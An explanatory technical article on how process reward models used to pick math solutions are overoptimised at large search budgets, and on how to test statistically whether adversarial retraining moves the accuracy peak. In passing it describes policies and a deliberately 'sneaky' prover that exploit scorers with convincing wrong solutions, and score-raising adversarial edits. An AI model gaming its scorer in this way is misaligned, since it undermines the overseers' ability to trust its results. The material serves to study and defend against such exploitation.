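# Tracking process reward model overoptimisation curves across rounds of adversarial retraining

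## Process reward models, search and the fall in accuracy at large budgets

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a written solution to a problem. Developers use PRMs mostly in mathematics, where a language model, called the policy, can write many solutions to the same problem and the PRM, called the scorer, ranks them to choose one. Accuracy usually rises with the number of samples because a larger pool is more likely to contain a right solution. Past some number it can fall, because a large enough pool will also contain wrong solutions that the scorer ranks above the right ones. Developers respond by retraining the scorer on those wrong solutions, sometimes over several rounds, in the hope that accuracy will not fall when they sample more.

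The outcome verifier, a simpler predecessor of the PRM, gives one score to a whole solution. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one for grade-school mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. This labelling is easy because a program can compare answers, but some solutions reach the right answer through bad reasoning and are still labelled right.

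A PRM needs a label for every step. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark each step positive, negative or neutral, and trained the PRM on the labels up to the first wrong step. Other developers replace the human labels by having the policy finish the solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that a human label concerns whether the step itself is correct, while the count estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that step.

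### One problem and three solutions

Lightman and colleagues illustrate their labelling screen with an algebra problem. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The answer is 14.

Suppose the policy writes three solutions. Solution A uses x for the numerator and 3x − 7 for the denominator, cross-multiplies to get 5x = 2(3x − 7), expands this to 5x = 6x − 14 and concludes that x = 14. Solution B starts with the same two lines but expands the bracket wrongly, to 5x = 6x − 7, and gets x = 7. Solution C reverses the subtraction at the start, writing the denominator as 7 − 3x, and gets x = 14/11 with no further mistakes.

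The PRM then gives every step a number between 0 and 1. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Solution | Final answer | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 (right) | 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| B | 7 (wrong) | 0.98, 0.95, 0.40, 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| C | 14/11 (wrong) | 0.30, 0.93, 0.94, 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

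To compare whole solutions, the developer has to combine each solution's step scores into a single number, which is called score aggregation. The minimum rule scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step. The product rule treats each score as the probability that the step is correct, so the product is the probability that every step is correct. The last-step rule uses only the final step's score.

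In the table, the minimum and the product both rank Solution A first. The last-step rule ranks Solution B first because "x = 7" follows from the faulty line before it. This rule makes more sense for a PRM whose scores estimate the chance of reaching the right answer, since the earlier error should then lower every later score too. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, trained a PRM of that kind and used its last score. Lightman and colleagues, who used labels for correctness, took the product, which they note slightly penalises solutions with many steps.

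The simplest way to use the combined scores is best-of-N, which samples N complete solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Here N is 3, and with the minimum or the product the system returns 14. Snell and colleagues used a weighted variant, which adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Under that variant, a single wrong solution with a very high score does less damage if many solutions reach the right answer. A developer who changed the selection rule between two rounds of retraining could therefore change the accuracy curve without improving the PRM.

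### Step-level beam search

Best-of-N pays for the whole of Solution C, even though its first line is already wrong. Step-level beam search uses the same scores earlier, while the solutions are still incomplete. In the version that Snell and colleagues describe, a search with four beams could run as follows:

1. The policy writes four candidate first steps.
2. The PRM scores them, and the search keeps the best two.
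3. The policy writes two continuations of each, which brings the number of partial solutions back to four.
4. Scoring, pruning and continuing repeat until the solutions are complete, and the scorer then picks among the four that remain.

For the fraction problem, the four first steps might be "the denominator is 3x − 7" in two wordings, the reversed "7 − 3x", and a less usual opening that calls the numerator 2k and the denominator 5k. A good PRM lets the search drop the reversed step at once and use the saved computation on better candidates. The unusual opening is also sound, and it is shorter because 5k = 6k − 7 gives k = 7 and a numerator of 14. But if few training solutions began that way, the PRM may give it a low score, and the search will discard it.

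Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, explain that a wrongly low score can permanently remove a promising branch, while a wrongly high score can lead the search to spend much of its budget on a dead end. They treat best-of-N as the special case of beam search in which each partial solution gets only one continuation, so candidates do not compete until they are finished. Beam search uses the PRM's scores at every step, so the PRM's errors have many more chances to affect the result.

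The search budget is the amount of search done per problem. Researchers measure it in samples for best-of-N, in beams for beam search, or in generated tokens when comparing methods that do different amounts of work per sample.

### Why more search can lower accuracy

Suppose the policy now writes 300 solutions to the fraction problem. Most resemble A, B or C, but one, Solution D, is new. It calls the numerator n, correctly finds that n = 14, computes the denominator as 3 × 14 − 7 = 35, confirms that 14/35 is 2/5, and gives 35 as its answer. Every equation is true, but the problem asked for the numerator. If the PRM gives its four steps 0.99, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.96, Solution D beats Solution A on the minimum, the product and the last step. Best-of-300 then returns 35 where best-of-3 returned 14, with the same policy and the same PRM.

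Real PRMs make this kind of mistake. Lightman and colleagues show an example from a problem about dog walkers, in which the solution combined a term from the right side of an equation with the left side without removing it from the right. The solution got 2 instead of the correct 5, and their PRM missed the error.

The general mechanism is a selection effect. A solution's score reflects its quality plus some error by the scorer, so a search for the highest score finds good solutions and also solutions that the scorer has greatly overrated. The larger the pool, the larger its largest error is likely to be. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect in a pool with one right solution and many wrong ones. The right solution gets one draw of the scorer's error, while the best-scoring wrong solution has the most favourable of many draws, so the wrong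 solution's score is biased upward even if the scorer's errors average zero.

Their pool is deliberately a hard case. Real pools often hold many right solutions, some of which also score highly by chance, so accuracy does not have to fall. At large budgets, accuracy depends on the very top of the ranking. Further sampling helps if the highest-scoring solutions the policy can produce for a problem are mostly right. If they are mostly wrong, enough sampling will eventually find a wrong one, however well the PRM judges ordinary solutions.

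*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model which ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-N. So if accuracy falls by more than chance would explain as N grows, the reward model's mistakes must be the cause.

The early rise in accuracy comes from coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled solution is correct. Going from one sample to ten raises coverage quickly, and a decent scorer turns much of that gain into accuracy. Later samples solve few new problems, because the policy has already solved most of those it can, but they keep adding wrong solutions at the same rate. Each extra sample therefore helps less while the risk of sampling a Solution D keeps growing, so accuracy peaks and then falls. The published curves average over many problems, so a flat stretch can combine some problems that are still improving with others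 that are already getting worse.

This decline in true performance as selection for the score gets stronger is called overoptimisation. An overoptimisation curve plots accuracy, as judged by a gold reference, against the search budget or another measure of the pressure on the scorer. The gold reference is whatever stands in for the truth. Here it is the known answer, 14, but it can also be a human grader or a stronger model. The peak budget is the budget at which the curve is highest, and the peak height is the accuracy there. Estimating either from noisy data takes care.

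Some of the scorer's errors resemble random noise, unrelated from one solution to the next. Others are systematic, giving too much credit to a whole type of solution. Snell and colleagues found that heavy search against their PRM sometimes produced solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little content, and sometimes solutions of only one or two steps. Joo and Klabjan treat such shared errors separately from random noise, since the scorer tends to misjudge similar solutions together. Retraining on new examples could plausibly correct shared errors, but would help much less with random noise.

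### Three shapes of curve

Results that disappoint at large budgets often go under the one name of overoptimisation, though they can have three quite different shapes.

Accuracy truly falls when it is lower at a large budget than at a smaller one with the same policy, scorer and search method. Cobbe and colleagues reported this early on, for best-of-N with an outcome verifier. They suggested that the risk of finding "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier" eventually outweighed the benefits of search.

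On a plateau, accuracy stops improving but does not drop. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that coverage kept growing with the number of samples, while two common selection methods, majority voting and reward models, levelled off beyond several hundred samples. The samples included correct solutions that these methods failed to select. Extra search here uses more computation without reducing accuracy. Accuracy might still fall at larger budgets, which only tests at those budgets would show.

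The remaining shape appears only when guided search is compared with another method. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search guided by a scorer with plain repeated sampling. Guided search started ahead and kept improving as the number of samples grew, but it improved more slowly, and repeated sampling overtook it at large budgets. They traced this mainly to pruning, in which the scorer ranked every workable partial solution too low, so the search dropped them all. Their curves show coverage, so no scorer had to choose a single final answer.

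Accuracy has a peak inside the tested range only if it falls at larger budgets. Retraining could be well worth doing if it raised a plateau or closed the gap with repeated sampling, but neither result would show that a peak had moved.

### One hardening round

A hardening round is one cycle of finding solutions that the scorer wrongly rates highly, labelling them and retraining the scorer on them. The data collection of Lightman and colleagues is a clear example for a PRM:

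1. The policy writes many solutions to each training problem.
2. The current PRM ranks them, and a program checks their final answers.
3. The developers take the highest-ranked solutions among those with a wrong answer.
4. Human labellers go through each one and mark its steps until they reach the first mistake.
5. The developers retrain the PRM on all the labels collected so far, and the next round uses the new PRM for the ranking.

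"Let's Verify Step by Step" uses the term "convincing wrong-answer" solutions for those that the PRM scores highly but that reach a wrong final answer. Selecting them for labelling is efficient because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each, though labellers still have to find which one. Hardening an outcome verifier takes less labelling work because the wrong final answer is itself the label.

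For the fraction problem, step 3 would bring up Solution D. The labeller would accept its algebra but mark the last line, "the answer is 35", as wrong. One such label will hardly change the PRM, but with many examples of solutions that answer a different question from the one asked, the PRM should learn to give their final lines low scores. Solution D would then score below Solution A, and best-of-300 would return 14 again.

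Sampling from an ordinary policy finds only the mistakes that the policy happens to make. To search for mistakes more directly, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used reinforcement learning to train a "sneaky" model that is rewarded for wrong solutions with high verifier scores. They added its output to the verifier's training data and repeated the process over several rounds. Their verifier scores whole solutions, so it is not a PRM, but the cycle is the same. They started each round from the original model weights and changed only the verifier's training data, which makes it easier to identify what caused a difference between rounds.

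Designers of a hardening round hope the peak will move to a larger budget, and preferably to a higher accuracy. The analysis by Dalal and colleagues gives this hope some support. In their model, the largest pool at which search still helps grows very steeply as the scorer's error shrinks relative to the quality gap between right and wrong solutions, so a modest improvement in the scorer could make a much wider search worthwhile.

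Hardening may not produce that kind of improvement, however. In the model, the scorer becomes more accurate on all kinds of solutions, whereas a hardening round corrects the mistakes that the last search found. The next-highest wrong solutions then move to the top of the ranking, and they may have been only slightly behind. The retrained PRM can also become too strict and mark down sound but unusual solutions, such as the one that began with 2k and 5k. In that case, the peak could move to a larger budget while accuracy at every small budget got worse.

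## How to test whether the peak has moved

To test whether a hardening round moved the peak, a researcher needs two overoptimisation curves, one with the old scorer and one with the retrained scorer, and has to keep everything else the same. For best-of-N, the test could run as follows:

1. Set aside test problems that nobody has used to train the scorer or to look for its mistakes.
2. Have the policy write N solutions to each test problem, and check every final answer.
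3. Score all the solutions with the old scorer and again with the retrained one, combining the step scores by the same rule.
4. Compute each scorer's accuracy at every budget from 1 to N.
5. Repeat the comparison with a scorer retrained on ordinary new data and, if the policy also changed between rounds, with each round's policy.
6. Work out how much of the difference between the curves could be due to chance.

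Writing the solutions usually takes more computation than scoring them. Two scorers can rank the same solutions, so comparing them requires only one pool of N solutions per problem.

### Accuracy at every budget from one pool

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formula for accuracy at a budget of k that averages over all possible draws of k solutions from one fixed pool. The more obvious method is to sample k solutions, check the one with the highest score, and repeat this many times. According to the paper, that takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results.

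Number the N solutions to a problem from the highest score to the lowest, and let c_i be 1 if solution i is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then draw k of the N at random. Solution i comes out on top only if the draw includes it and takes the other k − 1 solutions from the N − i ranked below it. Write C(N, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from N. Of these C(N, k) possible draws, solution i wins C(N − i, k − 1), so the accuracy at budget k is

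acc(k) = Σ [C(N − i, k − 1) / C(N, k)] × c_i, summed over i from 1 to N.

The researcher computes this for each test problem and takes the average.

Suppose a pool has four solutions to the fraction problem, two right and two wrong. The old scorer puts Solution D, which is wrong, first, then the two right solutions, then the other wrong one, giving the order 0, 1, 1, 0. With k = 2 there are six possible pairs. Solution D ranks highest in three of them, the first right solution in two and the second right solution in one, so accuracy is (2 + 1)/6 = 0.5. With k = 3, Solution D is in three of the four possible draws, and accuracy falls to 0.25. With k = 4, it is in the only possible draw, and accuracy is 0.

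Suppose hardening lowers Solution D's score just enough for it to swap places with the correct solution below it. The order becomes 1, 0, 1, 0.

| Budget k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scorer (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Retrained scorer (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Coverage | 0.5 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |

The two scorers must agree at k = 1, because there is only one candidate to choose. The old scorer's accuracy is highest at budgets of 1 and 2 and then falls. The retrained scorer's accuracy is still rising at 4, the largest budget a pool of four allows, so its peak is censored, meaning the data show only that it is at 4 or higher.

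With real data, the estimates become less reliable as k approaches N. At k = N there is only one possible draw per problem, so the estimate is just whether the top-ranked solution is right. The estimate used by Hosseini and colleagues is free of variance, as they describe it, only for a given pool. Another pool from the same policy would give a somewhat different curve. A pool should therefore be several times larger than the largest budget that matters. For budgets up to 64, Hosseini and colleagues sampled 128 solutions per problem, which is only enough for two separate sets of 64. They sampled 1,000 per problem for a longer curve on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

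The formula also requires every solution to have a different score. Hosseini and colleagues' worked example has ten solutions, two of which, one wrong and one right, share a score of 0.2. The formula gives a best-of-4 accuracy of 0.68 if the wrong one is listed first and 0.71 if the right one is. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) assign every tied solution the average correctness of its group, which gives an accuracy of 0.70 here. Ties matter for comparisons between rounds because a retrained PRM that gives many solutions a score close to 1 could produce more ties than the old one.

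Gui and colleagues studied best-of-N with reward models that score whole answers. They average the correctness of the solutions at each rank over all problems, and prove that the accuracy curve cannot change direction more often than this list of averages does. Accuracy can therefore fall only if, somewhere in the ranking, solutions with higher scores are right less often than those just below them. A researcher who sees a peak can look for that reversal directly.

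### Censored peaks

A curve that rises all the way to N is weak evidence about larger budgets, because some defects have little effect until the budget is large. Gui and colleagues show that a defect affecting only the top fraction δ of a scorer's ranking can change accuracy at budget k by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^k, the chance that at least one of k samples lands in that fraction. If the defect affects the top one in a thousand solutions, it can lower accuracy by at most 1 percentage point at a budget of 10, about 10 points at 100, and 63 points at 1,000.

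They simulated scores by adding random errors to the true quality, and drew some of the errors from distributions in which extreme values are fairly common. In theory, accuracy must then eventually fall back to that of a random pick, but in the mildest of these cases it was still rising at 512, the largest budget they tried.

A hardening round could likewise make a type of convincing wrong solution much rarer without removing it. If solutions like D went from one in a hundred to one in fifty thousand, a pool of 1,000 would rarely contain any, and the curve would look as if the problem had gone. The accurate conclusion would be that the peak is at 1,000 or beyond. If both the old and the retrained scorer are still improving at the largest budget, the test cannot show which peaks later.

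The curve can also be highest at a budget of 1. Gui and colleagues found this for three reward models on a programming benchmark. With one of them, Starling-7B, picking the highest-scored of 32 answers was 16.5 percentage points worse than picking one at random. For such a reward model, a peak at any larger budget would be progress.

### A formula for the curve

Some researchers fit a formula to the curve and read the peak from the fit. The best-known one comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted many precise measurements without paying human labellers, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the truth, and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then used the small models to pick answers to general instructions and recorded the large model's score for each pick. For best-of-n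 they found

R = d(a − b d), where d = √KL and KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

R is the gold score relative to that of an unselected answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection has shifted the distribution of answers from the policy's original distribution. The constant a sets how quickly selection helps at first, and b sets how strongly the harm builds up. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing budgets up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000.

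They attribute *b* mostly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and *a* partly to random noise in the model's scores. If they are right, hardening should mainly reduce *b*.

The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where its height is a²/(4b). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2 (a budget of about 147) and its height is 1.0. If a hardening round cuts b to 0.20, the peak moves to d = 2.5 (a budget of about 1,400) and its height rises to 1.25.

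| Scorer | a | b | Peak budget | Peak height | Score at 147 | Score at 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1.0 | 0.25 | 147 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Retrained | 1.0 | 0.20 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.20 | 1.25 |
| Retrained, but too strict | 0.9 | 0.20 | 430 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Cutting b by one fifth moves the peak from 147 to about 1,400 samples per problem but raises its height by only a quarter, from 1.00 to 1.25. The retrained scorer already reaches 1.20 with 147 samples, and the remaining 0.05 takes about 1,250 more. A developer who reported only the change in peak budget would make a useful but modest improvement look huge.

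In the last row, retraining has also made the scorer too strict towards good solutions, and *a* has fallen to 0.9. The peak budget nearly triples and the peak's height barely changes, but the new scorer is worse than the old one at every budget below 147.

Gao and colleagues also used their fitted formula for reinforcement learning, R = d(a − b ln d), to predict the effect of repeated retraining. In reinforcement learning, developers train the policy itself to get high scores. If they divide the same total distance d among k rounds and train a new reward model on fresh data for each, the predicted gain is b × d × ln k. Going from one round to two would add about 0.69 × b × d, and going from three to four only 0.29 × b × d. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues left for others to check.

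The best-of-n formula needs some caution when applied to mathematics. Under the formula, R eventually falls without limit. A reward score can do this because it has no natural floor, but accuracy must stay between 0 and 100 per cent, so it can follow the formula at most over a limited range around the peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning version of the formula fitted win rates well, which is somewhat encouraging because win rates are also bounded. But that result comes from training a policy and does not carry over to picking among samples.

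The expression for KL is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Their simplest counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true divergence cannot exceed ln 2 (about 0.69), its value when selection always returns 1, but the expression keeps growing with n. The expression is close to the true divergence when the policy is unlikely to write the same text twice among the n samples, as is often the case for long solutions. If a later round makes the policy more repetitive, however, the same n will produce a smaller shift than before.

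The formula for KL doesn't apply to beam search. It describes picking one of n complete, independent solutions, whereas beam search keeps and drops unfinished ones, and the surviving solutions share their early steps. Gao and colleagues left beam search for future work. They also warn against using KL to compare optimisation methods, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n. The search budget is a safer horizontal axis than KL.

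### Separating the scorer from the policy

Many developers retrain the policy along with the scorer, so it is natural to report how each round's scorer performs on solutions from the same round's policy. This shows how the whole system is improving, but a better policy can raise the curve even if the scorer has learned nothing, because it writes more correct solutions and may stop making the mistakes that the scorer fails to catch.

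A cross-round grid tests each round's scorer on candidates from each round's policy, which separates the effects of changes in the scorer from those of changes in the policy. The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the budget at which accuracy peaks and the accuracy at that budget.

| | Policy 0 | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer 0 | 32, 60% | 64, 66% | 128, 70% |
| Scorer 1 | 32, 61% | 64, 67% | 128, 70% |
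| Scorer 2 | 32, 61% | 64, 67% | 128, 72% |

Retraining the scorer did not move the peak. Within each column of the grid, where the policy stays the same, retraining raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points and left the peak budget unchanged. Scorer 0, which was never retrained, gets nearly the same results as the retrained scorers when paired with the newer policies. Along the diagonal, where the policy and scorer both change, the peak moves from 32 samples (60 per cent) to 64 (67 per cent) and then 128 (72 per cent). A reader who saw only those three cells might wrongly conclude that each hardening round had doubled the peak budget.

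The cells away from the diagonal can reveal other problems. If Scorer 2 does worse than Scorer 1 on Policy 0's solutions, retraining has made the scorer miss mistakes it used to catch. If Scorer 0 judges Policy 2's solutions more accurately than Scorer 2 does, the policy may have learned to exploit the scorers it trained against.

It is unclear how much a better policy alone moves the peak. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same KL for both, though the larger policy gained less from selection. However, they compared only two policies and measured them with a reward score, and neither policy had been trained on a mathematical scorer's choices.

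The grid takes fairly little compute for best-of-N. Three rounds need three pools of solutions, and each of the three scorers ranks every pool. Beam search takes more compute because the scorer affects which solutions the policy writes, so every cell needs a new search.

Hosseini and colleagues published best-of-64 accuracies on programming problems by verifier round and generator round, and accuracy improved more across verifier rounds than across generator rounds. These results cover only one sampling budget, so they cannot show whether a peak moved. A full cross-round grid needs a curve of accuracy against sampling budget for every pairing of verifier round and generator round.

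A grid of fixed policies is harder to set up when the researcher applies pressure by training the policy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested several ways of starting each round. One was to reset the policy to the same starting model before every round, so that differences between the rounds' curves reflected the reward model and its data rather than the policy's earlier training.

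### Controls

The test problems have to be new to the scorer. A retrained scorer may have memorised answers to problems in its training data, which would help it at every budget. The researcher also needs fresh candidates in every round, because studying a pool for mistakes can influence what developers label next. To keep the comparison fair, both the old and the new scorer should rank each fresh pool.

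Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, apply a similar rule to deliberate attacks. They took correct solutions to grade-school problems and searched for edits that made the answer wrong but raised the PRM's score. They then retrained the PRM on these edits and ran a new search, counting a weakness as repaired only if the second search could no longer exploit it. The share of successful edits fell from 14.8 per cent to between 3.7 and 7.4 per cent. The largest score increase from an edit fell proportionally less, from 0.333 to about 0.2.

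That difference matters for large budgets, where a search is likely to find the worst remaining weakness. Shihab and Afrin simulated 576 types of weakness of known severity. After they repaired 96 per cent of them, the worst one left was still 62 per cent as severe as the worst at the start. Counting repaired failures is therefore no substitute for measuring the curve. Shihab and Afrin also checked that best-of-4 accuracy had not suffered, but a budget of 4 is too small to show a later peak.

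A hardening round also gives the scorer more data, which may help regardless of what the data contain. Gao and colleagues found that a reward model of fixed size overoptimised less when trained on more ordinary comparisons. Using four times as much data made a difference, but running through the same data four times instead of once did not. Wolf and colleagues got clearly better results from a reward model trained on the data of all rounds together than from one trained on a sample of constant size.

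To show that the adversarial data made the difference, the researcher needs a control scorer retrained on an equal amount of ordinary new data. Both scorers should start from the same weights and train for the same number of steps. If hardening uses 10,000 labelled steps from high-scoring wrong solutions, the control should use 10,000 labelled steps from randomly chosen solutions. The control data should also have a similar mix of right and wrong solutions, because otherwise the hardened scorer may differ only in having learned to give lower scores in general. The gap between the two scorers estimates the effect of the adversarial selection.

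Hosseini and colleagues used a similar baseline. They compared three rounds of 16 solutions per training problem with a single round of 48, so both versions used the same number of samples. This isolates the benefit of working in rounds, but not the benefit of choosing convincing mistakes, because neither version selected solutions by their score.

The scorer's accuracy is easier to interpret alongside coverage and majority voting. Coverage is the highest accuracy any scorer could achieve with the same pool. In the example with four solutions, the retrained scorer reaches 0.67 at k = 2, where the maximum is 0.83. If accuracy stops rising because coverage has stopped rising, a better scorer will not help and the developer needs a better policy. Majority voting returns the most common final answer without using a scorer. A hardened PRM whose peak has moved to 500 samples is of little use if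 a majority vote among the same 500 is more accurate.

The rules for combining step scores and selecting answers must also stay the same between rounds. For one widely used PRM, Shihab and Afrin found 44 successful edits when they averaged the step scores, but only one when they took the minimum. With averaging, extra steps with high scores could hide a bad one. The selection rule can matter as much. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), performance with ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while performance with a rule that lowered the scores of unusual answers kept improving.

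### Uncertainty

Overoptimisation curves are often nearly flat around the peak. In the example using Gao and colleagues' formula with b = 0.25, the score stays within 2 per cent of its maximum between about 50 and 500 samples. Small random errors can therefore put the highest measured point almost anywhere in that range.

In a real example, Gui and colleagues had a policy write 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems, and ranked the answers with Tulu-3 8B, an openly available reward model. They varied what the reward model could read, and measured how far accuracy fell from its peak to its value at the full budget of 256 answers.

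| Input to the reward model | Peak budget | Fall by 256, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 64 | 0.5 | −1.2 to 2.2 |
| Masked question and answer | 96 | 0.8 | −0.7 to 2.3 |
| Shuffled question and answer | 16 | 1.0 | −1.4 to 3.4 |
| Answer only | 4 | 6.0 | 3.2 to 8.8 |

Neither the curve with the question masked nor the one with it visible falls by more than chance could explain, so there is no good evidence that either peaks below a budget of 256. The difference in their peak budgets, 96 with masking and 64 without, is therefore not good evidence that masking moved the peak. Only the answer-only curve clearly falls.

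The intervals in the table are wider than usual because the highest of many noisy points is likely to be high partly by luck, so an ordinary interval would tend to overstate the fall from that point. Gui and colleagues used simultaneous intervals, which have to hold for all the compared budgets together, and counted a fall as real only if the whole interval was above zero. Another precaution is to choose the peak budget on half of the problems and measure accuracy at that budget on the other half, as they did when testing whether limiting the budget would help.

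The researcher can get the intervals by bootstrapping over problems. They draw 500 problems at random with replacement from a test set of 500, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keep all of each problem's candidates together. They then recompute both scorers' curves and record the peak budgets, the peak heights and the falls. The spread of each number over a few thousand repetitions shows how uncertain it is. Resampling individual solutions instead would make the results look much too precise, because 256 solutions to one problem provide far less information than solutions to 256 problems.

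Both scorers rank the same candidates for the same problems, so comparing them problem by problem makes the test more sensitive. Suppose that at a budget of 64 the old scorer picks a right solution for 300 of the 500 problems and the retrained scorer for 320, a gain of 4 points. If the retrained scorer got 35 problems right that the old one got wrong, and lost 15 that the old one got right, the standard error of the gain is only 1.4 points and the gain is probably real. If the two results came from unrelated sets of problems, the standard error would be about 3 points and the gain could easily be luck.

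McNemar's test uses the same idea for single right-or-wrong results. *Better Call Reward* (2026) applied it to a legal reasoning model before and after training against a flawed reward. Of 320 held-out examples, 141 went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. When best-of-k accuracy is averaged over many draws, each problem's result is a fraction, so a paired bootstrap is the better choice.

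Resampling problems does not capture the randomness of retraining. Two scorers trained on the same data with different random seeds can have different curves, so a single retrained scorer may peak later only because of its seed. Wolf and colleagues ran most of their comparisons with eight seeds. Even two or three would show a developer whether the curves differ more between rounds than between seeds.

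Because the peak budget is so unstable, a report should also give the peak height and the loss at the largest budget. The loss is the peak accuracy minus the accuracy at the largest budget tested. In the example with four solutions, it is 0.5 for the old scorer and 0 for the retrained one. The paired change in this loss is often easier to estimate than the change in the peak budget, and it is still meaningful when one of the peaks is censored. Errors in the answer key can distort it too, since the solutions a large search selects may be wrong in ways the key does not catch.

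Suppose the old scorer's accuracy peaks at 64 and is clearly lower at 1,000, while the retrained scorer's accuracy is still rising at 1,000. If the loss of accuracy also shrinks by more than chance would explain, the researcher can report that the peak moved from about 64 to at least 1,000. If the interval for the change in that loss includes zero, the data do not show that the peak moved, even if the two highest points are far apart.

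## What counts as the truth: the gold references in use

To draw either curve, the researcher needs a gold reference to determine which selected solutions are correct. With a different reference, the same scorer and solutions can give a different peak, or none.

A fifth solution to the fraction problem, Solution E, correctly writes 5x = 2(3x − 7), wrongly expands this to 5x = 6x − 7, as Solution B did, and then concludes that x = 14. That doesn't follow from the faulty line, which gives x = 7, but it happens to be the right answer. A program that compares final answers will therefore accept Solution E, although a person who reads the steps will reject it.

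Researchers can choose among six main kinds of judge.

| Judge | What it measures | Cost | Known errors | Unusual solutions found at large budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer matching | Whether the final answer equals the known one | Almost nothing | Accepts right answers with wrong reasoning; some keys are wrong | Labels all of them, but cannot tell sound ones from lucky ones |
| Human step labels | Whether each step is correct, up to the first mistake | Several trained readers per solution | Readers disagree, especially on hard problems | Can label them, but only if people read each new selection |
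| Monte Carlo rollouts | How often a given policy gets from a partial solution to the right answer | Typically 4 to 16 completions per step | Accept wrong steps the policy recovers from; reject sound steps it cannot finish | Unreliable if the policy rarely writes such steps |
| Larger reward model | Agreement with a bigger scorer | One scoring pass | May share the smaller scorer's mistakes | Unreliable, because they may be unlike its training data |
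| Expert grading of proofs | Whether the whole argument is valid and complete | The most expensive per solution | Experts miss errors and differ on how much detail a proof needs | Can label them, slowly |
| Formal proof checking | Whether a proof follows from the rules of a formal language | Cheap to check, expensive to translate | The formal statement may not match the problem | Can label them once someone has translated them |

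### A peak that final answers can hide

Suppose a researcher tests one scorer at three budgets, first with the answer key and then with people who read the steps. The numbers are invented.

| N | Right final answer | Share of these with invalid reasoning | Right answer and valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 5% | 66.5% |
| 32 | 76% | 10% | 68.4% |
| 256 | 80% | 25% | 60.0% |

Final-answer accuracy, scored against the answer key, rises throughout the tested range, up to 256. Accuracy under the step-level judge peaks at 32 and is lower at 256 than at 4.

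If a is the final-answer accuracy and f is the share of correct-answer solutions with invalid reasoning, the accuracy counting only valid solutions is a(1 − f). Going from 4 samples to 256 raises a by a seventh. That gain would have offset an invalid share of up to about 17 per cent at 256 samples, but not one of 25 per cent.

The answer key could also hide a successful hardening round. Suppose retraining cuts the invalid share at 256 from 25 to 10 per cent and changes nothing else. Valid solutions at 256 rise to 72 per cent and the step-level peak moves from 32 to at least 256, but the final-answer curve does not change.

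It is unclear how often real curves behave like this. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read the solutions that best-of-N and several step-level searches selected, at budgets of up to 256. Accuracy generally rose with the budget, whether judged by the answer key or by the human readers, and the gap between the two persisted, so they did not find the fall in the invented example. But their test sets had only 90 to 100 problems, so the standard error of a difference between two budgets could be as large as 7 points. Their scorers also had not been through repeated hardening.

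Coverage needs the same correction. Wang and colleagues found a much larger share of invalid solutions when they counted a problem as solved if any sample reached the right answer. Under a step-level judge, even a perfect scorer can succeed only on problems with at least one valid solution, and the share of such problems can be well below the coverage measured with an answer key.

### How often right answers come from wrong reasoning

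The distinction goes back at least to *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022), which separated final-answer error from trace error, meaning mistakes in the reasoning. The paper concluded that final-answer labels efficiently reduce final-answer error, but that reducing trace error takes feedback on the steps or something that approximates it.

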